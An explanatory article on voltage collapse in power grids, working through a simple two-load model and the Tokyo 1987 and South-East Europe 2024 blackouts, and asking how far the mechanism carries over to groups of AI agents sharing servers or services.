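# Voltage Collapse in Power Grids as a Precedent for Cascading Failure Among Interacting AI Systems

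## How a power grid holds its voltage

A voltage collapse is a progressive, uncontrolled fall of voltage in an electric power grid that can no longer deliver the power its loads demand. According to Mansour and Cañizares's *Voltage Stability*, large interconnected grids first had this problem in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Principles for Efficient and Reliable Reactive Power Supply and Consumption*, a 2005 staff report of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), lists voltage collapse among the causes of blackouts in France in 1978, Tokyo in 1987, Québec in 1989 and, twice in the summer of 1996, on the US West Coast. The devices that drive the voltage down can all be working as designed, with each restoring its own part of the grid and thereby adding to the strain on the whole.

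Controllers that each act sensibly on local measurements can together bring down the power grid they share. *Voltage Instability* (Van Cutsem, 2000) traces the problem to loads that recover their consumption after a disturbance, past what generators and lines can together provide. Whether groups of AI agents could bring down a shared system in the same way is far less settled. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, often calling tools. Groups of agents commonly share the servers that run their models, online services that cap how many requests each user may send, and markets in which they buy and sell. Whether any of these can fail the way a grid does depends on details of the grid's behaviour, beginning with the two kinds of power it carries.

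### Active and reactive power

Voltage is roughly like the pressure of water in a pipe, and current is like the flow. Long-distance lines run at 230,000 volts or more because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which wastes less energy as heat. Transformers then lower the voltage in stages to the 120 or 240 volts used in American homes. Because a grid has so many voltage levels, engineers state each voltage as a fraction of its normal value, or "per unit". A 400,000-volt line that has dropped to 384,000 volts is at 0.96 per unit, and so is a wall socket that is 4% low. In normal operation, the per-unit voltage drops by a few percent between the power station and the customer.

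Almost all bulk grids use alternating current, in which voltage and current swing back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. The current usually peaks later than the voltage because motors and transformers work through magnetic fields, which take in some energy and return it in every cycle. If the two peaked together, all the power would flow one way, from generator to load. Active power, measured in watts, is the average power over a cycle, and it turns motors and lights lamps. Reactive power, measured in vars, is the part that flows back and forth and averages to zero. For a voltage V and a current I that lags it by an angle φ, active power is P = VI cos φ and reactive power is Q = VI sin φ. By convention, a motor "consumes" reactive power and a capacitor "supplies" it. Consumption lowers the nearby voltage and supply raises it.

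FERC's staff compare reactive power to the effort of staying upright while walking across a trampoline, which doesn't move the walker forward but is necessary for walking.

Reactive power also uses up a line's capacity. The squares of the active and reactive power on a line must add up to no more than the square of its capacity, so a line rated at 100 that carries 60 of reactive power can carry only 80 of active power. The line itself also consumes reactive power, in proportion to the square of the current, although a lightly loaded line supplies a little on balance. Reactive power is therefore hardest to move during large power transfers, which is when the grid most needs it. If the only spare supply is far away, the extra current that brings it in lowers the voltage all along the route.

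People who consider only a grid's active power can overlook its need for reactive power. The Electricity Advisory Committee, which advises the US Department of Energy, describes a court case in which an expert witness testified that certain generating units could close immediately because other sources had spare active power. The witness did not account for the reactive power those units supplied to their area or the considerable time needed to build local replacements.

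Unlike frequency, voltage is a local quantity. All the generators in an interconnected grid turn in step, so a shortage of active power anywhere slows them all, and a device anywhere on the grid can detect the shortage at its own terminals as a drop in frequency. A shortage of reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, but instruments a few hundred kilometres away may record nothing unusual.

### The devices and what they measure

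Power grids hold their voltage mainly through thousands of automatic devices. The fastest of the devices relevant here is the generator's voltage regulator. A generator's rotor is an electromagnet, and the current through it largely determines how much reactive power the generator supplies. The regulator measures the voltage at the generator's own terminals and, when that voltage falls, raises the rotor current smoothly and almost instantly. It receives no information about how much reserve neighbouring generators have left or about the voltage at the far end of the line, where the customers are. The terminal voltage also gives others little warning that the generator is nearing its limit, because it can stay exactly on target until the generator can supply no more reactive power.

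The generator limiter ends this support by capping the rotor current before its heat does damage. The limiter acts sooner for larger overloads, because a rotor can carry about twice its permanent limit for only a few seconds but a mild excess for much longer. Once capped, the rotor current stays fixed and the generator no longer holds its voltage. The limiter responds to the condition of its own machine and not to the grid's, so it tends to withdraw support when voltage is already low. Rotor current also has a lower limit, below which the machine becomes less stable. Grid engineers usually worry about the upper limit, but the Iberian blackout involved the lower one, according to slides from ESIG (2025), a grid engineering association.

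Further down the network, where few large generators connect, the tap changer regulates voltage. It measures the voltage on the customers' side of a transformer and, if that voltage stays outside a narrow band, changes the transformer's turns ratio by one step. Van Cutsem's lecture slides *Long-term voltage stability* (2019) give a step size of 0.5 to 1.5%, with a wait of 30 to 60 seconds before the first step and about 10 seconds between later ones. The delay is meant to let brief disturbances pass without wearing out the contacts. A tap changer creates no reactive power. It raises the voltage on the customers' side by lowering it on the other side, which it does not measure. Once the customers' voltage returns to normal, their equipment draws as much power as before, and the transmission network must carry the full load again, even if its own voltage is still low.

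Switched capacitors add reactive power. A typical controller measures the voltage at its own substation and connects a block of capacitors when the reading falls below a set band. Switching takes less than a second, but once disconnected, an ordinary bank has to discharge for two to fifteen minutes before it can be reconnected. A more serious weakness is that the bank's output falls with the square of the voltage, so at 0.9 per unit it supplies only 81% of its normal reactive power. Generators with spare rotor current do not have this weakness, which is one reason grid operators pay more for their reactive power.

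These devices can also work against each other. *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues, 2020) cites an event in which an unplanned outage weakened part of a regional network, and tap changers and capacitors there then made the voltage oscillate. Each kind of device changed the network in steps that triggered the other kind. Tap changers at successive voltage levels can also trigger one another, so engineers set the ones at higher voltage to react faster. Timers set in advance coordinate the devices, which ordinarily exchange no messages.

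A protective relay measures current or voltage at one line, generator or load, and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect that equipment when the reading crosses a set limit. It acts within a fraction of a second on a short circuit, but engineers allow longer delays for overloads, which take time to cause damage. The relay's reading doesn't show where the current will go after the equipment is disconnected. Current divides among all available paths, with more flowing along those that impede it less, so when a loaded line is disconnected, the remaining lines immediately pick up its flow, whether or not they have spare capacity.

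### Instability in seconds and in minutes

Some loads draw less power when the voltage falls. A plain heating element's power, for example, falls with the square of the voltage. Van Cutsem notes that if every load behaved this way, there would be no voltage instability, only low but steady voltages in severe cases. Instability arises from load restoration, the tendency of loads and their controllers to return to their earlier power draw after a voltage drop. The speed of this return distinguishes two kinds of instability.

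Short-term voltage instability develops within seconds, which leaves control-room operators almost no time to act. Electric motors usually cause it. When the voltage drops, a motor's power drops too, then recovers in about a second as the motor slows and draws more current. If the voltage is too low, the motor cannot keep turning against its load and stalls. The stalling voltage can be as low as 0.7 per unit for large industrial motors, while small appliances and heavily loaded motors stall at higher voltages. A stalled motor that stays connected draws a large current and a great deal of reactive power, which holds the voltage down and can stall nearby motors. Hatziargyriou and colleagues call this the most typical case. Mansour and Cañizares instead emphasize badly tuned generator regulators and the power electronics that connect some equipment to the grid.

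Long-term voltage instability develops over minutes, sometimes hours. Tap changers, thermostats and generator limiters drive it. A heater on low voltage gives off less heat, so its thermostat keeps it on for longer. Across thousands of homes, more heaters are then on at any one moment, and their total power rises back towards its old level over several minutes to tens of minutes. Tap changers also restore demand in this period, generally faster than thermostats do. Meanwhile, generator limiters reduce the maximum power the grid can deliver. The grid becomes unstable when the recovering demand exceeds that maximum, which engineers read off the tip of a graph called the nose curve.

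Voltage instability usually makes the voltage fall, but in a few grids it has made the voltage rise. This can happen when lightly loaded lines and capacitors supply more reactive power than the generators can absorb. The limiter that matters in this case is the one that keeps a generator's rotor current from falling too low.

### Collapse, cascade and blackout

A cascading failure is a sequence in which each failure shifts stress onto other parts and so makes further failures more likely. A blackout is a loss of supply to the customers in an area, whatever the cause. Both often accompany a voltage collapse, though each of the three can happen without the others. Low voltage makes relays disconnect lines and generators, which lowers the voltage further, and customers lose power. FERC's description of voltage collapse includes equipment tripping as the voltage falls.

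A voltage collapse can occur without a cascade. In a small grid that Van Cutsem simulated, the loss of one line circuit made the voltage fall to 0.75 per unit, where it stopped because the tap changer had run out of steps. Nothing else disconnected, and customers still had a supply, though a very poor one. The North American outage of August 2003 was a cascade that cut off some 50 million people, but FERC's staff say it was not a voltage collapse as engineers have traditionally used the term, even though reactive power ran short beforehand. A blackout can also occur without a collapse or a cascade. A car that hits a utility pole can black out a street, and grid operators can cut power deliberately, as they did in parts of Ontario, which had rolling blackouts for more than a week after the 2003 outage until full power returned.

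The same care applies to AI agents. An error that passes from one agent to the next resembles a cascade, but it does not show that the agents share anything whose total output falls when they demand more from it. Many agents making the same choice at once is neither a cascade nor that kind of collapse.

### The single-outage rule

Grid planners assume that equipment will fail without warning. Their main protection is the N-1 criterion, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes in its 2004 final report on the 2003 blackout. Operators must run the grid so that it can lose any single element, including its most important generator or line, and still keep currents and voltages within emergency limits. After such a loss, they work out which further loss would now be the worst. Under North American policy at the time, they had at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back to a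 state that could survive that one as well. A few areas, such as dense cities or places where several lines hang from the same towers, must withstand two losses at once.

The rule covers some of what the local devices miss, because checking it requires simulating each possible loss on a model of the whole network, which no tap changer or relay does. The rule protects less well against several failures in quick succession. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force warns that multiple failures in one area are more likely to be linked than random, and that planners should therefore have foreseen them. The accuracy of the simulations also depends on how well they represent the devices. The Task Force found, and FERC's staff repeat, that a common feature of major US outages was that planners had overestimated how much reactive power the generators would produce.

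## How voltage collapse happens: a worked example

A network with just one source, one line and two loads can undergo voltage collapse. *Voltage Collapse Stabilization* (Avraam, Rines and colleagues, 2018) analyses such a network with direct current. Apart from the source, the model contains only a line with limited capacity and loads that keep adjusting until they receive the power they need. It has no generator limiters or protective relays, and direct current involves no reactive power.

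### One line and two loads

The source holds a constant voltage E at one end of the line. All the loads connect at the other end, so they share one voltage, V. Conductance is the current that flows per volt. The line has conductance L, load i has conductance gᵢ, and G is the sum of the loads' conductances.

The voltage across the line is E − V, so the line carries a current of L(E − V). The loads together draw a current of GV. These are the same current, which gives

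V = EL / (G + L).

Power is voltage times current, so load i receives Pᵢ = V²gᵢ, and all the loads together receive

P = V²G = (EL)²G / (G + L)².

When the loads raise G, they draw more current but the voltage falls. While G is small, the extra current outweighs the lost voltage and P rises. The slope of P with respect to G is (EL)²(L − G)/(G + L)³, which is positive for G below L and negative for G above it. The most power the line can deliver is therefore E²L/4, at G = L. The voltage at that point is E/2, and half of the power leaving the source heats the line.

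Each load has a fixed power demand and a controller that changes the load's conductance at a rate equal to the demand minus the power received. The conductance therefore rises when the load receives too little power and falls when it receives too much. A computer's power supply similarly draws more current when its input voltage drops, which keeps its output constant.

With E = 1 and L = 1, the line can deliver at most 0.25, so it can supply two loads that each need 0.10, for a total of 0.20. Setting G/(G + 1)² equal to 0.20 gives G² − 3G + 1 = 0, which has two solutions, G = 0.382 and G = 2.618. Both deliver 0.20, but the line wastes much more power at the higher G. At G = 0.382, the voltage is 0.724, the source supplies 0.276, and the line wastes 0.076. At G = 2.618, the voltage is only 0.276, the source supplies 0.724, and the line wastes 0.524.

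Only the equilibrium at 0.382 is stable. Adding the two controllers' rules together shows that G rises at a rate of 0.20 − P. If G is a little below 0.382, the loads receive less than 0.20, so the controllers raise G. Between 0.382 and 2.618 the loads receive more than 0.20, so G falls back to 0.382. Above 2.618 they again receive less than 0.20 and the controllers raise G, but now this reduces the power further. In the model's units of time, a small deviation from 0.382 shrinks at a rate of 0.234, while a small deviation from 2.618 grows at a rate of 0.034. Avraam and colleagues prove that, for any number of loads, an equilibrium is stable only if G is below L.

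### A weaker line

Suppose a fault removes part of the line's conductance. The line can lose up to a fifth of it and still deliver 0.20. If L drops to 0.85, for example, the loads settle at G = 0.518 with a voltage of 0.62, which is poor but steady.

If L drops to 0.75, the maximum falls to 0.1875. The loads still need 0.20, so every value of G leaves a shortfall and the controllers raise G without end. The table shows the network's state from the moment of the fault.

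| G | Voltage | Total power | Power per load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.382 | 0.663 | 0.168 | 0.084 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.024 |

At first the controllers' response helps. Between G = 0.382 and G = 0.75, each load's power rises from 0.084 to 0.094, so someone watching only the delivered power would think the network was recovering. But the voltage falls throughout, and past G = 0.75 the same response reduces the power delivered to both loads.

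The shortfall is smallest near the maximum, so G changes most slowly there. A milder fault makes this slow stretch longer. If L dropped to 0.79, the maximum would be 0.1975, and the voltage would fall past the critical point at about a fifth of the speed it reached later. Real collapses can follow this pattern. In *On voltage collapse in electric power systems*, Chiang, Dobson and colleagues (1990) analysed collapses in which the voltage falls slowly at first, then faster and faster. They modelled the fall as motion along a single path starting where the equilibrium disappears, which makes it possible to compute the collapse in advance.

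Growing demand can cause the same failure on an intact line. In a simulation with three loads, Avraam and colleagues raised demand gradually, and the voltage collapsed as soon as the total reached the maximum. Van Cutsem thinks a large disturbance, such as the loss of a line or generator, is the more realistic cause.

### What one load gains and the others lose

Each load's own power gives a misleading picture of the network. If load i raises its conductance while the others keep theirs fixed, its own power changes with a slope of

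(EL)²(L + G − 2gᵢ) / (G + L)³.

For two or more equal loads, 2gᵢ is never larger than G, so this slope is always positive. Each load therefore gets more power by raising its conductance, even when G is above L and total power is falling. The slope is negative only for a load whose conductance exceeds that of the line and all the other loads combined.

On the weakened line at G = 1.5, each load has a conductance of 0.75 and receives 0.0833 in power. If only one load's conductance rises to 0.85, its power rises to 0.0866 and the other's falls to 0.0764, so the second load loses about twice as much as the first gains. If both conductances rise to 0.85, each load receives 0.0797, less than before.

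The controllers in the model don't calculate any of this. They raise the conductance whenever there is a shortfall, even if the last increase didn't raise the power, so even a single load on an overloaded line would collapse. A controller that checked its results could prevent collapse with a single load, because that load's power is the total power. The check would be much less useful with two equal loads. After both had raised their conductance from 0.75 to 0.85, each controller would measure a drop in power, but its load would receive even less if it alone went back to 0.75. Neither controller has the measurement of total power that would reveal the problem.

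### Collapse as a game

Avraam and colleagues describe the network as a game in which each load is a player that chooses its conductance. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In a local Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own choice slightly. The paper proves that every stable operating point is a local Nash equilibrium, and that the only full Nash equilibrium is voltage collapse, where every conductance goes to infinity. On this reading, a network in normal operation avoids collapse only because its loads adjust in small steps. Once demand exceeds the maximum, the local equilibria disappear and the small steps lead to collapse.

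This result depends heavily on the payoff that the paper assigns to each load. The paper worked backwards from the control rule, choosing a payoff whose slope with respect to gᵢ equals the load's shortfall, so the controllers increase the payoff by construction. At very high conductance, a load receives almost no power and its shortfall is nearly its whole demand. Each further unit of conductance adds about that amount to the payoff, so the payoff grows without limit as the power the load receives approaches zero.

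That is an odd measure of benefit. A more natural payoff would be how close a load's power comes to its demand. Normal operation would then be a full Nash equilibrium, because every load would receive exactly what it needs and none could do better. The paper's claim that selfish behaviour is the underlying cause of collapse therefore depends partly on its choice of payoff, and its claim that collapse is each load's best strategy depends entirely on that choice.

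The comparison with a tragedy of the commons has firmer support. In a commons, each herder gains from putting another animal on a shared pasture, but overgrazing harms them all. If both loads on the weakened line stopped at a conductance of 0.375, each would receive 0.094, or 94% of its demand. Either load could then get its full 0.10 by raising its conductance to 0.43, which would leave the other with 0.087. *Voltage Collapse Stabilization in Star DC Networks* (Avraam and Mallada, 2021) draws this comparison, although it proves the collapse from the load equations alone, with no payoff function. Both papers also design controllers that shed load by dividing the necessary cuts among loads that can accept less power.

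### The nose curve

Engineers usually show the maximum on a nose curve, which looks like a nose in profile pointing right. Delivered power is on the horizontal axis and load voltage is on the vertical. For the direct-current network, the curve is P = LV(E − V). It starts at the top left, where the loads draw nothing and the voltage is E. As the loads draw more current, the curve moves right and slopes down more and more steeply until it reaches the tip, where the power is E²L/4 and the voltage is E/2. It then turns back and runs down to the left until power and voltage are both zero.

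A fixed demand is a vertical line on this graph. With L = 1, the line at 0.20 crosses the nose at voltages of 0.724 and 0.276. Cutting L to 0.75 shortens the nose by a quarter, so the line at 0.20 passes to the right of the tip.

In an alternating-current grid, the tip also depends on reactive power. Van Cutsem's simplest model has one generator, one purely reactive line and one load. If the load neither consumes nor supplies reactive power, the tip is at a voltage of 0.71 per unit. If the load consumes 0.4 units of reactive power for each unit of active power, the maximum active power falls by about a third and the tip moves down to 0.60 per unit. If capacitors make the load a net supplier of reactive power in the same ratio, the maximum rises by almost half, but the tip moves up to 0.89 per unit.

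A grid with many capacitors can therefore carry more power, but its voltage can still be nearly normal when it is close to collapse. Simpson-Porco, Dörfler and Bullo, in *Voltage Collapse in Complex Power Grids*, warn that capacitor banks keep the voltage within its permitted range and so hide how little margin remains.

The direct-current model captures some behavior of alternating-current grids. Avraam and Mallada note that their results also hold for a purely reactive alternating-current star network. Simpson-Porco and colleagues studied reactive power in networks of any shape, assuming that generators hold their voltages constant, and derived a condition that guarantees a stable, high-voltage equilibrium. For one line and one load, it requires reactive demand to stay below E²B/4, which is the direct-current formula with the line's susceptance, B, in place of its conductance.

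They also compared the voltage drops their theory predicts with those from more detailed calculations on eleven standard grid models, the largest a model of the Polish grid with nearly 2,400 nodes. For the least accurate of the eleven, the theory overestimated the largest voltage drop by 3.8% on average. The grids were under normal stress, far from collapse, so the comparison is better evidence for the simplified equations than for the theory's ability to predict when a grid will fail. The theory also assumes that generator voltages stay constant, so it leaves out the generator limiter.

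### Two controllers in a simulated grid

In Van Cutsem's simulation, a distant grid supplies most of an area's power over a long transmission line, and a local generator with a voltage regulator and a limiter supplies the rest. A transformer with a tap changer connects the transmission network to the customers.

The simulation begins when the line loses one of its circuits. The generator's rotor swings for a few seconds and settles, and after about ten seconds the transmission voltage is steady near 0.96 per unit. But the customers' voltage is low, so they draw less power than before, and the generator's rotor current has jumped to 3 per unit, above its permanent limit.

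The tap changer waits 20 seconds and then moves one step every 10 seconds. At first each step raises the customers' voltage, as intended. The higher voltage also restores some of their demand, which lowers the transmission voltage. The generator's regulator responds by raising the rotor current further, so the already overloaded generator supplies more and more reactive power.

Then the limiter caps the rotor current, and the transmission voltage drops sharply. The tap changer still measures a low voltage on the customers' side and keeps stepping, but the next steps have almost no effect, and later ones lower the voltage they are meant to raise. The decline stops at about 0.75 per unit, when the tap changer runs out of steps.

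On the nose curve, the grid starts on the upper side of a large nose. Losing the circuit shrinks the nose, and the grid moves to a slightly lower voltage and power. The tap changer then moves it along the new curve towards higher power. When the limiter acts, the nose shrinks again, and its tip now lies to the left of the demand that the tap changer is acting to restore. Each further step then moves the grid along this smallest curve, around the tip and down the lower side.

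The tap changer's effect reverses because of the shape of the curve. Van Cutsem (2019), in *Long-term voltage instability*, shows this for customers whose equipment has a fixed conductance. If the transformer reduces the voltage by a ratio r, the equipment acts on the transmission network like a conductance equal to its own divided by r². Each tap step lowers r and so increases this effective conductance, just as the controllers in the direct-current example do. Because the equipment's own conductance is fixed, the customers' voltage depends only on the power that reaches them. Increasing the effective conductance therefore raises both the power and the customers' voltage on the upper side of the nose, but lowers both past the tip.

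By the same reasoning, a tap changer can hold only the equilibrium on the upper side of the nose. Suppose a small disturbance pushes r too high. On the upper side, the customers' voltage falls, so the tap changer lowers r again. On the lower side, the customers' voltage rises, so the tap changer raises r further from the equilibrium.

The reversal also occurs with other kinds of load. *Reverse action of on-load tap changer in association with voltage collapse* reproduces it with a model of an electric motor. Van Cutsem also cites an incident in Brittany on 12 January 1987 with the same characteristics as the simulated collapse. In a real grid, a resting point like the one at 0.75 per unit would probably not last, because protective relays could disconnect equipment at such a low voltage and any further rise in demand would reduce the delivered power.

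The outcome was worse when Van Cutsem made a small change to the simulation, having the local generator produce more active power before the fault. The same sequence followed until the transformer ratio reached 0.82. By then, a process lasting minutes had removed the conditions for stability over seconds. The generator, with its rotor current capped, fell out of step with the rest of the grid, and the voltage began to swing up and down. Most likely, a relay would then disconnect the generator, the overloaded lines would trip and the area would black out.

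### How fully loads recover

The direct-current model assumes that every load returns to exactly its earlier power. According to Van Cutsem, customers behind a tap changer come close to this, as long as the tap changer has steps left. A motor recovers almost all of its active power, but its reactive power first falls with the voltage and then climbs until the motor stalls.

The power drawn by heaters with thermostats recovers only up to a point. If the voltage drops far enough, the heaters stay on permanently, so their total power can rise no further and they behave like plain heating elements. Thermostats matter mainly in winter and where tap changers have failed to restore the voltage.

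Several power companies have measured the combined effect by lowering an area's voltage in a single step and recording how the load changed. The load dropped at once, then partially recovered over several minutes. Thermostats, tap changers closer to the customers and automatically switched capacitors contributed to the recovery, and people's reactions to the reduced supply may have too.

Loads that can recover only part of their power can prevent a complete collapse. Suppose neither load in the direct-current network could raise its conductance above 0.5. On the weakened line, the voltage would stop falling at 0.43, and each load would receive 0.092 instead of the 0.10 it needs. The tap changer that ran out of steps had a similar effect in the simulated grid.

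### Two routes to collapse

A grid can collapse because it has no equilibrium left. In the direct-current example, weakening the line brings the two equilibria closer together until they meet at G = L and then vanish. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation, and Ian Dobson and Hsiao-Dong Chiang built the theory of voltage collapse around it in *Towards a theory of voltage collapse in electric power systems* (1989). Simpson-Porco and colleagues still call it the most important fundamental effect in voltage collapse, alongside the limits of generators and transformers.

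Those limits can also cause instability more abruptly. In 1992 Dobson and Lu described how a stable grid can become unstable and start to collapse the moment a generator reaches its reactive power limit.

Some researchers have disputed how much the bifurcation explains. *Bifurcations, Chaos and Crises in Power System Voltage Collapse* reports that in power system models the voltage can collapse before the equilibria meet. It describes a voltage that fluctuates irregularly within bounds until a small change in conditions lets it leave them and collapse. The tip of the nose curve is therefore an upper limit on the demand a grid can serve, but the voltage can still collapse at lower demand.

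A grid can also collapse while a stable equilibrium still exists, if a disturbance pushes it too far away to return. With its line intact, the direct-current network can deliver 0.25, and the loads need only 0.20. If a short circuit holds the loads' voltage at zero, the loads receive nothing, and their controllers raise G by 0.20 per unit of time. G takes 11.2 units of time to climb from 0.382 to 2.618. If the short circuit ends before then, G falls back to 0.382 and the network recovers. If it ends later, the voltage collapses even though the line is undamaged and demand is below the maximum.

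In a real grid, an electric motor slows down during a nearby short circuit. Van Cutsem explains that if relays take too long to clear the fault, the motor stalls instead of speeding up again, and the voltage collapses even though the grid has an equilibrium in which the motor runs normally. In 2012 Dobson and Wu studied how such stalls spread from motor to motor in a simple system.

The two routes call for different remedies. If no equilibrium is left, operators have to restore capacity or reduce demand. If an equilibrium exists but the grid can't reach it, the grid already has enough capacity, and operators have to bring the loads back within reach of it, for instance by disconnecting stalled motors. Delay can make both remedies necessary. Fully repairing the weakened line, which restores L to 1, rescues the network only if G is still below 2.618. For a similar reason, the longer operators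 wait, the more load they have to shed.

### What a collapse requires

A voltage collapse requires all of the following, and so does any failure of the same kind in another shared system, such as a server that many AI agents use:

- The loads share a supply whose total output peaks and then falls as they draw harder.
- A load that receives too little draws harder, and goes on doing so after the total has begun to fall.
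- The loads have enough room to keep increasing their draw. Tap changers still have steps left, for example, and heaters are not yet on all the time.
- The demand that the loads are restoring exceeds the maximum deliverable power, or a disturbance has pushed the system out of reach of its stable equilibrium.
- Nobody reduces the demand or restores the supply in time.

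## Two heatwave collapses: Tokyo in 1987 and South-East Europe in 2024

Hot weather can push a grid towards collapse in two ways. It raises demand from air conditioners. It also makes power lines sag towards trees, where they can short-circuit and disconnect, which lowers the maximum power the grid can deliver. The Tokyo collapse of 1987 came from rising demand. In South-East Europe in 2024, the grid lost two lines before its voltage fell.

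### Tokyo, 23 July 1987

The Tokyo collapse happened on a very hot day, as people went back to work after lunch. *Great Advances in Power System Stabilizing Technology triggered by the Wide-area Outage* (Egawa, 2009) attributes the voltage collapse on the Tokyo Electric Power Company's bulk network to an abnormally fast rise in demand at that time. About 2.8 million households and offices lost power. In 2006, the Japan Times Weekly's *Blackout hits Tokyo, vicinity as power lines hit by crane* still ranked it as the company's largest blackout since its founding in 1951.

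The surge came from many people making the same choice at once. It was dangerous because the grid was already heavily loaded, and on a cooler day the grid could presumably have served it.

The direct-current network with one line and two loads shows why a steady rise in demand can end so abruptly. On the intact line, raising demand from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the voltage from 0.89 to 0.72. The next 0.04 of demand lowers it to 0.60, and the last 0.01 before the maximum lowers it to 0.50. Anyone extrapolating from the early part of the rise would greatly overestimate how much more demand the line can carry. The speed of the rise matters too, because operators need time to start generators or reduce demand.

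In Egawa's explanation, no line or generator broke, which is why the event mattered to engineers. The single-outage rule doesn't cover a case in which nothing breaks and demand keeps rising, and when demand rises quickly, the last check can be out of date within minutes. According to Egawa, the blackout set off intensive research in Japanese industry and universities. Engineers also found, for the first time on a real grid, that its power-flow equations had more than one voltage solution, like the two points where a fixed demand crosses the nose curve. Five years later, *An Analysis of Voltage Instability Phenomena in Power Systems* (Yorino, Matsuoka and colleagues, 1992) described the contribution of load dynamics to collapse as a major recent topic. Researchers still disagreed about whether to model loads as static or as changing over time.

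The Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan (IEEJ) has since turned the weekday surge in demand after lunch into a simulation exercise. In IEEJ's *個別 VQC 方式を用いた電圧安定性解析例*, an example of voltage stability analysis, demand on a ten-generator model grid grows by 400 MW a minute. That rate adds as much demand in under nine minutes as the South-East European grid lost in 2024. The exercise demonstrates a controller that keeps the voltage stable during the surge. At each substation, the controller measures the voltage on both sides of the transformer, whereas an ordinary tap changer measures only the customers' side. The controller switches capacitors if the voltage on the transmission side leaves its permitted band, and moves the tap changer if the voltage on the customers' side does.

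### South-East Europe: a grid that passed its checks

On Friday 21 June 2024, temperatures reached 35 to 40°C in Podgorica, Sarajevo and Vlorë, and demand in the region was about 10% above the average for the working week. *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, estimates that air conditioning made up 30 to 35% of consumption. The area was also importing a lot of power. For the hour after noon, electricity cost €176 per megawatt-hour in Albania and €75 in Greece. The imports loaded the lines heavily, so the lines consumed more reactive power.

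Several lines were out of service for maintenance. Operators had also disconnected the 400 kV line between Tuzla and Višegrad in Bosnia and Herzegovina because the voltage there had been too high the night before. High voltage is a seasonal problem in the region. A lightly loaded line supplies reactive power, which raises voltage, so disconnecting one is an accepted remedy. Within about half a day, parts of the same grid went from too much reactive power to far too little. ENTSO-E still concluded that the disconnection was crucial for the stability of the Višegrad hydroelectric plant.

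Security simulations run the day before the collapse and on the day itself found no single outage that would seriously overload the main network. One regional centre simulated the loss of the 400 kV line from Zemblak in Albania to Kardia in Greece, the second line to fail on the day. It predicted that a 150 kV line to Greece would carry 134% of its rating, but that the problem would stay local. However, the simulation assumed that the first line to fail, between Ribarevine and Podgorica in Montenegro, was still in service.

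After that line was lost, the operators had about twelve minutes to reassess the grid. Montenegro's control-room model stopped at the Albanian–Greek border and treated the Zemblak–Kardia line as a fixed flow of power, so it could not simulate losing that line. Bosnia and Herzegovina's model stopped sooner, at the border between Montenegro and Albania. Albania's model included Montenegro but not Bosnia and Herzegovina or Croatia, and it showed no violations between the two faults. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on Balkans blackout in summer 2024* summarises the problem as the operators' lack of an overall view of the region's grid.

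Even with a wider model, operators might have missed the danger if they had checked only for overloaded lines. ENTSO-E lists the failure to detect overloads and the failure to detect voltage instability as separate root causes, and recommends that operators regularly assess voltage stability when they plan.

### From the first fault to the blackout

The main events, in local time, were these:

| Time | Event |
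|---|---|
| 12:09:16 | The 400 kV Ribarevine–Podgorica line short-circuits through vegetation and disconnects. |
| 12:21:33 | The 400 kV Zemblak–Kardia line does the same. |
| 12:21:44 | An overload relay disconnects a 220 kV line between Albania and Kosovo. |
| 12:21:46 | An overload relay disconnects a 220 kV line within Montenegro. |
| 12:21:51 | Low voltage shuts down the direct-current cable between Montenegro and Italy. |
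| 12:22:06 | An overload relay disconnects a 220 kV line between Bosnia and Herzegovina and Montenegro. |
| 12:24:22 | Three more lines disconnect in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and within seconds the voltage in the affected area is zero. |
| 12:33 | Operators take the first step to restore supply. |
| About 16:00 | All four operators have finished restoring their load. |

The first fault did little visible harm. The voltage on the 400 kV network at Podgorica dropped from 404 to 394 kV, well within the normal range. It then drifted down to 388 kV before the second fault took it to 373 kV. The second fault also started a cascade, moving so much current onto the remaining lines that three of them disconnected within 33 seconds.

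For the next two and a quarter minutes no more transmission lines disconnected, but the voltage was unsustainably low. Before the final line outages, it had fallen to about 340 kV on Albania's 400 kV network and 310 kV on Montenegro's, and to 270 kV (0.68 per unit) at Velebit in Croatia. It then dropped suddenly and reached zero three or four seconds later.

The frequency stayed within its safe range throughout, both inside and outside the affected area. Many grids automatically disconnect some customers when the frequency falls too low, but this was a shortage of reactive power, so such a scheme would not have been triggered. No automatic scheme disconnected customers for low voltage either, and no operator disconnected any manually.

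The affected area lost 2,214 MW of generation and about 3,500 MW of load. Bosnia and Herzegovina lost 1,365 MW of load, Albania 1,102 MW, Croatia 700 MW and Montenegro 338 MW. Balkan Green Energy News' *Balkans blackout on June 21 occurred after two overhead lines tripped* reports that Bosnia and Herzegovina, almost all of Albania and Montenegro, and parts of Croatia had no electricity for three hours. The operators reported no injuries or property damage, and none estimated the economic cost. The rest of continental Europe was not significantly affected, according to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Operators could therefore restore power using lines from neighbouring countries.

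### What the tap changers did

ENTSO-E includes the automatic action of transformers among the root causes. Its records show that their tap changers moved little after the first two faults and a great deal after the next few. After the first fault, some in Montenegro and the nearby parts of Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina moved, mostly by a single step. After the second, those in Montenegro moved by one step at most, most of those in Bosnia and Herzegovina did not move, and none in Croatia did. The next line disconnected only about ten seconds later, and a tap changer's built-in delay is usually longer than that.

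Once the voltage had dropped further, almost all the automatic tap changers in Montenegro moved. Those in Bosnia and Herzegovina moved by several steps, and many in Croatia reached their last step. With the typical delays that Van Cutsem gives, a tap changer could take roughly eight to eleven steps in the two and a quarter minutes before the final outages. Every move was in the direction that raises customers' voltage and therefore the demand on the transmission network.

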